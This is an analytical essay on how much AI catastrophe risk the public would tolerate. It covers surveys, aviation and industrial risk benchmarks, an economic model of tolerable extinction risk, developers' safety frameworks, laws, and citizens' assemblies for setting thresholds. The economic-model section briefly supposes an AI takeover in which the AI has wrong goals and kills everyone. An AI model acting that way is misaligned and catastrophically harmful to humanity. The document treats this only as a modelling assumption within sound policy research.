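Some polls come closer to measuring tolerance by asking whether anyone should build advanced AI at all. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The survey described "superhuman AI" as systems that far exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks. Thirty percent thought nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Only 16% wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as fast as possible.

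"Confirmed safe" is a condition with no stated probability. It could mean no risk, a risk of 1 in a million or a risk of 1 in 1,000, and nothing in the survey favors one of these readings over the others.

Judging benefits and risks separately, 67% of respondents thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% thought that possible extinction was a good reason not to. At least 33% must have held both views, but their answers don't show how likely extinction would have to be before it outweighed the science. Another 23% called possible extinction a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI, but some of them may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter rather than being willing to risk it.

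### A 1% risk for 20 more years of life

A 2025 survey of 933 Australians put numbers on the trade. University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) identifies it as the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports three results that bear on tolerance:

- 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
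- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

Noetel's article does not give the exact questions, the answers people could choose from, or the period over which the 1% risk applied. If respondents could say they were unsure, fewer than half accepted that risk. "Catastrophe" may have meant human extinction to some people and a few million deaths to others.

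In the third result, half of the respondents refused a 1% risk, but this does not show that the limit is about 1%, because the researchers chose that figure and offered enormous benefits in return. Some people may also have refused because they doubted the offer. Only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, so many may have expected the true risk to be higher or the benefits never to arrive.

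The second result doesn't show that 0.5% is a tolerable risk either. Someone who would wait ten years to reach 0.5% might wait another ten to reach 0.05%. Waiting is also a much bigger sacrifice for some people than for others. People who dislike AI give up nothing, while a 75-year-old who hopes for new cures may give up everything the technology could offer them.

The first and third results are hard to combine into a single limit. If 94% expected aviation-level safety and half did not refuse the 1% risk, at least 44% must have given both answers. Yet a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 amounts to about a million expected deaths a year, some 7,000 times as many as aviation causes. The two answers may still be consistent if these people expect companies to make AI as safe as aircraft but would accept much more danger for a large enough reward. In that case, the 94% figure measures the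 standard people want rather than the most risk they would tolerate.

### From one flight to the year 2100

Noetel's article puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million and the yearly death toll at about 150. It compares these figures with forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. It concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times as risky as flying, or 30,000 times according to AI experts.

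The article does not show its calculation, but it seems to compare expected deaths per year. Its image of five Dreamliners crashing every day supports this reading, because 150 deaths multiplied by 4,000 is 600,000 deaths a year, or about five full large airliners a day. Dividing 2% by 1 in 30 million also gives 600,000, but that would compare a single flight with 75 years of AI.

The table uses one set of assumptions that comes close to both published ratios: extinction would kill eight billion people, any lesser catastrophe would kill a tenth as many, and the expected deaths are spread evenly over 75 years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites the forecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction, and the AI experts' 3% comes from the forecasting study that Mandel cites.

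| | Forecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Chance of a lesser catastrophe by 2100 | 1.62% | 9% |
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 43 million | 312 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 580,000 | 4.2 million |
| Multiple of aviation's 150 deaths | 3,900 | 28,000 |

The ratio depends heavily on how often a person flies. The 150 deaths are a worldwide total, and many people never fly. Someone who takes ten flights a year has a yearly risk of about 1 in 3 million. On the forecasters' figures, each person's yearly risk from AI is about 1 in 14,000, which is roughly 200 times that flyer's risk, rather than 4,000 times.

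A yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 is slightly below the British limit of 1 in 10,000 for people living near a plant. The same forecast can make AI look thousands of times too dangerous or just about tolerable, depending on the benchmark. Neither the British limit nor aviation's safety record was meant for judging a danger that could kill everyone at once.

Counting expected deaths also treats 150 deaths a year as equivalent to a 1 in 53 million chance each year that everybody dies. The Australians who wanted AI to be as safe as flying did not necessarily agree that these are equivalent, and they may not have had a death rate in mind at all. Aviation safety also means licensed pilots, inspections and an investigation after every crash, and someone could want all of these for AI without knowing how often aircraft crash.

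The claim that estimated AI risk exceeds what people would tolerate is better supported than any figure for the size of the gap. Growiec and Prettner list estimates of the chance of AI doom that range from below 0.01%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95%. Even a 0.01% chance of extinction by 2100 would mean about 70 times as many expected deaths a year as aviation causes. If people really want AI to match aviation by this measure, nearly all of the listed estimates exceed the risk they would accept.

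### If the risk were 0.01%

Half of the Australians surveyed refused a 1% risk of AI catastrophe, but a regulator would also need to know how many would refuse 0.01%. Noetel reports answers for two lengths of delay, but only one level of risk, on the question of accepting risk in exchange for progress on climate change and longer lives.

The answers might not change much. In the genetically engineered wheat experiment, most absolute refusals held even when harm was very unlikely, and scope insensitivity could have a similar effect here.

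Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to versions of the question with risks of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. If refusals fell from 50% to 35% and then 15%, a regulator could see roughly how many people would accept each level. If refusals stayed at 50%, researchers would have to find out whether people objected to any such gamble or could not tell the probabilities apart. It would help to ask the same people to explain their answers and to ask them about a familiar danger at the same three levels.

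The answer format also has to allow for small numbers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, using a slider that started at zero and moved in steps of one percentage point. Someone who thought the chance was 1 in 10,000 had to choose either zero or 1%, which is 100 times too high. The same slider would be even less suitable for setting a limit on risk, because nearly all the limits used for other hazards are far below 1%.

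A result from one country may not hold in another. In their review of opinion research, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) found that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain. They also warn that survey results depend heavily on how researchers frame the question, whom they ask and when. Differences between countries are a particular problem for AI catastrophe, because a frontier developer's mistake could kill people in countries where nobody has asked them what risk they would accept.

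### How much risk an economic model allows

Economists can also calculate a tolerable risk without asking anyone. Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between two futures. In one, humans stay in charge, the economy grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no risk of extinction. In the other, AI takes over and the economy grows by, say, 30% a year, but there is a probability *p* that the AI has the wrong goals and kills everyone immediately. Extinction has a value of zero, so the highest risk the planner will tolerate is

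*p* = 1 − (value of the safe future / value of the fast-growing future)

If the fast-growing future is worth twice as much as the safe one, the planner will accept a 50% risk of extinction.

Those values depend mainly on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When risk aversion is 2, the value of a year's consumption is 1 − 1/*C*, where *C* is consumption as a multiple of the bare minimum for survival. Consumption at 100 times the minimum already has a value of 0.99, and unlimited wealth could raise that only to 1, so there is little reason to risk extinction for further growth. When risk aversion is 1 or less, the value of consumption has no upper limit, and enough growth can justify a very large risk.

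Growiec and Prettner consider a risk aversion of 1.5 realistic. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3% a year, this gives a tolerable risk of 0.28%. The paper gives 0.0028% in one passage, but 0.28% in both its table and its discussion of the results. The growth rate matters much less than risk aversion. If AI raised growth to only 5%, the tolerable risk would still be about 0.11%.

The result also depends on how far current consumption is above the minimum needed to survive. The published figures imply that it is about 47,000 times that minimum, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1. If the minimum were $940 a year, or about $2.60 a day, current consumption would be only 50 times the minimum. The last column of the table shows the tolerable risk on that assumption.

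| Risk aversion | Published tolerable risk | Tolerable risk if consumption is 50 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1% |

A more plausible minimum therefore makes the central estimate about 30 times looser. People who quote 0.28% as the tolerable risk of extinction rely on an assumption about the minimum as well as on the choice of 1.5.

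More fundamentally, the model may be a poor guide to public tolerance because its range for risk aversion comes from studies of individuals' economic behaviour. A person's reluctance to gamble with income may reveal little about their attitude to extinction. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that people may accept a greater risk of their own death than of humanity's extinction. They also point out that a few political leaders and company executives will probably make the decision, and that these people may be unusually willing to take risks.

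The Australians' answers offer a rough check on the model. With risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. In an economy growing by 30% a year, this is equivalent to staying about seven years behind, since the economy becomes eight times larger in that time. Four in five Australians would wait ten years to remove less than half as much risk. Even if some of them had a lesser catastrophe than extinction in mind, they seem more cautious than a planner who would accept a 45% chance of extinction for faster growth.

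## Whether a deliberating panel could set usable thresholds for frontier AI

Surveys and economic models suggest very different answers to how much AI risk people would tolerate, and survey respondents have only minutes to think about the question. A panel could take months, as North Vancouver's task force on landslides did. But regulators and frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, would have to be able to apply its answer.

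### How developers and lawmakers set limits now

Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are limits on what an AI system can do before the company must add safeguards or stop. For example, a model crosses OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself if it makes a generation's worth of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

A risk threshold instead limits the probability and severity of harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a company that, by releasing a model, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with the model's help. They consider risk thresholds more principled but much harder to apply. A developer can test whether a model answers difficult questions about viruses, but no test measures the probability that the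 model will lead to a pandemic.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. No developer had stated a tolerance that combined the probability of harm with its severity. xAI used a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept.

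Almost every developer scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on its risk tolerance. The scores cover only what companies had written down by late 2025, and some policies may have changed since. Some policies also measured risk relative to competitors. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer had created the same danger without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. Such a clause makes the limit depend partly on the least careful competitor, regardless of what the public would tolerate.

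California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice do not set a maximum probability of catastrophe. SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as relying on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. The RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The EU code asks developers to set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own policy, but it cannot use that power to enforce a probability limit if the company has never stated one.

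Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps, the first of which is the lack of definitions for acceptable harm and risk thresholds. The committee wants the government to decide which risks society should accept, answer to Parliament for those decisions, and take advice from research, innovation and academic institutions. It does not include the public among these advisers.

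### The case for lay input

Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer with no stated risk tolerance still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, which makes the tolerance hard for outsiders to examine. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's agency. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

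Koessler and colleagues suggest how a risk threshold could influence practice without deciding each release directly:

1. Decide what probability of a given harm is acceptable.
2. Model the ways in which an AI system could cause that harm.
3. Find the capabilities at which the risk would exceed the limit.
4. Choose safeguards that would bring it back below the limit.

The last three steps need technical experts. The first step requires deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on safeguards and what to do about uncertainty, and experts have no special authority on these questions. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to define risk thresholds, and note that regulators can involve the public.

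Xiyue (2026) makes a similar distinction in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*. A citizens' assembly is a large deliberating panel, usually chosen by lot. Xiyue thinks assemblies are well suited to judging how much risk a society should bear, but poorly suited to diagnosing technical failures, which takes speed, expertise and sometimes secret information. The post's main example is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a long-term emissions target into policy proposals. Because the convention started with a target, it is better evidence that an assembly can work out how to meet a limit than that it can choose one.

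Experts seem less keen on using public preferences. For Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 166 experts rated statements on a scale from −2, for strong disagreement, to 2, for strong agreement. The survey went mainly to a network of specialists who advise the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. These were the average ratings of three statements about who should set thresholds:

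| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |

The experts generally wanted several groups to share the task. Panels of stakeholders were the most popular of five options, if the chart of their answers runs from least to most popular, as it seems to. But a stakeholder panel could consist entirely of companies, officials and academics. People's preferences appear to be the least popular of nine ways to justify a risk threshold, behind expert opinion, cost-benefit analysis and limits from other industries. The experts may have doubted that people have stable preferences about such risks, a reasonable worry given how unstable survey answers can be.

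The OECD also ran a public consultation with 45 participants. Twelve of them stressed expert assessment as a way of setting thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation. The participants were not typical of the public, since 11 of them recommended the paper by Koessler and colleagues when asked for useful reading.

### An assembly to set the pace

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang (2026) give a different reason for involving the public. They compare the AI race to a hunt in which the hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag but will chase a hare if they expect the others to leave. Similarly, developers and the American and Chinese governments would gain from a shared slowdown, but each fears that the others will race ahead.

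On this account, the companies need assurance that their rivals will keep to an agreed pace more than they need to be forced to keep to it themselves. Independent evaluators inside each company could check this. But if the companies choose the evaluators and write the risk thresholds, rivals have little reason to trust the findings. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both developers and national governments.

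The proposed assembly would decide how fast frontier AI should advance, rather than set a risk threshold. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" as moderating when developers may build AI above a specified capability level. If an assembly used this definition, it would have to settle on a capability level and a date, but it could do so without naming a tolerable probability of catastrophe. The hardest part of the proposal is probably getting both Beijing and Washington to accept such an assembly as neutral.

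### Dividing one limit among 20 releases

Suppose a panel decides that frontier AI as a whole may pose a yearly risk of no more than 1 in a million of an event that kills a million people. This amounts to one expected death a year worldwide. Yet extending the British limit for a single industrial activity to a million deaths, with a slope of 1, would give a limit 100 times stricter.

If developers release 20 models a year and the regulator divides a total annual risk limit of 1 in a million equally among them, each model is allowed a risk of 1 in 20 million. This assumes that a model is dangerous only in the year of its release. If models stay in use for three years, 60 are in use at any time and each one's share falls to 1 in 60 million. A company could also get five shares instead of one by splitting a release into five minor versions.

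The regulator then needs an estimate of each model's risk. Koessler and colleagues call such estimates "highly unreliable". Forecasts of AI doom differ so widely that two teams could disagree a thousandfold about a single model. One might put the model's yearly risk at 1 in 200 million, a tenth of its share, and the other at 1 in 200,000, a hundred times its share.

The panel's figure would hardly matter in that case, because the two teams would reach opposite verdicts under any limit between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000 a year. Choosing 1 in a million rather than 1 in 3 million, for example, would not change whether either team approved the model.

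How the regulator combines the two estimates matters much more:

| Estimate used | Yearly risk | Compared with the limit of 1 in 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1 in 200 million | a tenth of it |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 6.3 million | 3 times higher |
| Ordinary average | 1 in 400,000 | 50 times higher |
| Higher | 1 in 200,000 | 100 times higher |

Only the first line would allow the release. The panel could choose the rule as well as the limit, since how cautious to be when experts disagree is not a technical question. It might decide that the highest estimate from any qualified team counts unless other teams can show what is wrong with it. This rule would need some protection against teams that produce extreme estimates to block every release.

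### Decisions that need no exact probability

The burden of proof may be the most useful thing for a panel to settle. In the example, a developer cannot prove that its model meets the limit, because one qualified team disagrees, and a regulator cannot prove that the model exceeds it. Whichever side bears the burden of proof will therefore lose. Many respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted safety confirmed first, which in effect puts the burden on developers. A panel could examine that view more closely, including how it would delay medicines.

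Panels could also decide where severe harm begins. The existing definitions start at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in California, more than 100 deaths at xAI and thousands of deaths or grave injuries at OpenAI. They also imply very different exchange rates between lives and property. If xAI's thresholds of 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage are meant to be equally serious, one death corresponds to about $10 million. On the same assumption, OpenAI's rate is something like $100 million per death or grave injury. A lay panel is at least as entitled as a company to say whether $1 billion in damage belongs in the same category as 100 deaths. Members who refused to compare the two could set separate cut-offs. Legislators could copy the result into a statute.

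A ranking of harms would have a more modest use. If a panel thought an engineered pandemic much worse than a financial collapse, a regulator could test models for dangerous biological skills first and demand stronger safeguards against their misuse. The regulator could not tell from the ranking when those safeguards were good enough.

The panel could give a verdict on a capability threshold. Experts would describe what a model can do, who might misuse it and which safeguards are available, and the panel would say whether the company may release it. This avoids deriving the threshold from a probability, which could require measuring very small effects. Suppose ten groups a year try to cause a pandemic that would kill a million people. If the limit allows one model to add a 1 in 20 million chance of such a pandemic each year, the model may raise each group's chance of success by only 1 in 200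 million. If safeguards stop 99% of the attempts to use the model, the allowed increase rises to 1 in 2 million. Researchers can measure how much a model helps volunteers with laboratory tasks, but they would need millions of volunteers to detect an effect that small.

The verdict would still imply a tolerance for risk that the panel had not stated. One panel could approve a model because it thought the danger remote, and another could approve the same model because it thought the benefits enormous. A regulator should therefore ask for the panel's reasons as well as its verdict, or it will not know how to apply the verdict to the next model.

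### What past AI panels have discussed

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore (2026) describes several attempts by companies to consult the public:

| Organiser | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Harassment in virtual reality |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | about 1,000 Americans | Principles for an AI model to follow |
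| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | over 1,000 people each time | Chatbots' openness with users, cultural sensitivity and storage of data |
| Anthropic, 2025 | nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries | How people use AI and what they hope for |

In the last of these, an AI system interviewed the participants, so they did not deliberate with one another. Landemore does not mention any of these exercises including a question about the tolerable probability of a catastrophe or producing a numerical limit. Anthropic did train a model on the American principles, and in some areas its answers were less biased than those of the standard model.

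Universities have organised panels too. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence as the first national public assembly on governing AI.

The newer proposals also have participants state principles or make choices instead of estimating probabilities. Landemore wants a quick worldwide consultation through AI chatbots, then online deliberation between people, and finally national assemblies that feed into a global one. Participants would say what they want from AI, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. The resulting document would not be legally binding, but Landemore hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* sketches a council of randomly selected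 citizens that would choose among "constitutions", documents that specify an AI model's values. Companies would have to adopt one of the chosen documents to get federal contracts, so the council would have more immediate power than Landemore's assembly, but only over companies that wanted those contracts.

### Objections to a numerical limit

Critics of risk thresholds can argue that a limit on a risk nobody can measure is worse than none, because it rewards companies for producing low estimates. Koessler and colleagues accept that this incentive exists and recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them until estimates improve. That seems right, and it weakens the case for asking a panel for a number first. British nuclear regulators could work with a limit when their estimates of a major release varied by a factor of ten. If estimates vary by a factor of 1,000, the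 choice of estimator decides whether the risk falls within the limit. Still, a published limit would oblige a company to publish an estimate for comparison, and outsiders could then challenge the reasoning behind it.

AI development is also so fast that a panel that met for six months might deliver its verdict on a model that developers had already replaced. Ziosi and colleagues write that policymakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait. Speed affects some decisions more than others. A statement that 1,000 deaths count as severe harm does not go out of date when a new model appears, but a list of dangerous capabilities may. A standing panel could review that list every few months. For emergencies, Xiyue suggests that an assembly set limits on official action in advance and review afterwards whether officials kept to them.

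A panel without experience of AI catastrophes would also probably borrow a figure from another industry, as North Vancouver's did, and such figures are easy to misread. In American aviation, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. For a machine that ran day and night, that would be about 1 in 114,000 a year, which is about 11 times stricter than the British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for someone living near a plant. Members who overlooked the different time units could think it was 100,000 times stricter. Neither figure concerns an event that kills a million people. Organisers could withhold such comparisons, but then members would have little help in understanding small probabilities and might look the figures up at home.

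The organisers' wording could also influence the result. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%, and every poll worded the question differently. Some of the gap may reflect differences in timing or samples. Unlike poll respondents, a panel can rewrite the question, but only if the organisers allow it. A developer that pays for a panel on its own products has an obvious reason to refuse such changes.

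Using AI to run the discussion could add another source of bias. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 frontier models with people surveyed in 88 countries and found that the values expressed in the models' output were often more extreme than the average respondent's. If such a model summarised a worldwide consultation, the summary might understate disagreements. Landemore suggests using several models and having people check the results.

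### Testing whether panels agree

Researchers could find out how much comparisons and question formats matter by running many panels at once. Suppose they recruit 36 panels of 12 people, or 432 people in total, far fewer than took part in Meta's 2022 forum. Every panel hears the same evidence and then sets a yearly limit on the probability that AI causes an event with a million deaths. The researchers assign the panels at random to six versions of the task:

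| Comparison shown | Panels that write their own figure | Panels that choose from a list |
|---|---|---|
| British limit, 1 in 10,000 a year | 6 | 6 |
| Aviation limit, 1 in a billion per flight-hour | 6 | 6 |
| None | 6 | 6 |

The list would run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion a year and include the option "no level is tolerable". Every panel would also rank the same five harms, choose a cut-off for severe harm, decide who bears the burden of proof and judge the same capability threshold.

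The researchers would have to compare panels instead of individuals, average the limits with a geometric mean, and count refusals separately. If limits from panels given identical materials typically differed by a factor of about three, 12 panels for each comparison would be enough to estimate how much changing the comparison shifts the limits, to within a factor of about 2.5 in either direction.

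If panels that saw the British figure typically set a limit of 1 in 100,000 and those that saw the aviation figure typically set one of 1 in 100 million, no regulator could honestly present either as the public's tolerance. The panels might still agree on other questions, such as who should bear the burden of proof. If 30 of the 36 placed it on developers, regardless of the comparison they saw, a regulator could use that verdict with some confidence.

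The panels could also agree because they all received the same briefing. To check this, the researchers could ask two teams with opposing views of AI risk to write separate briefings, and give each one to half of the panels in every version.
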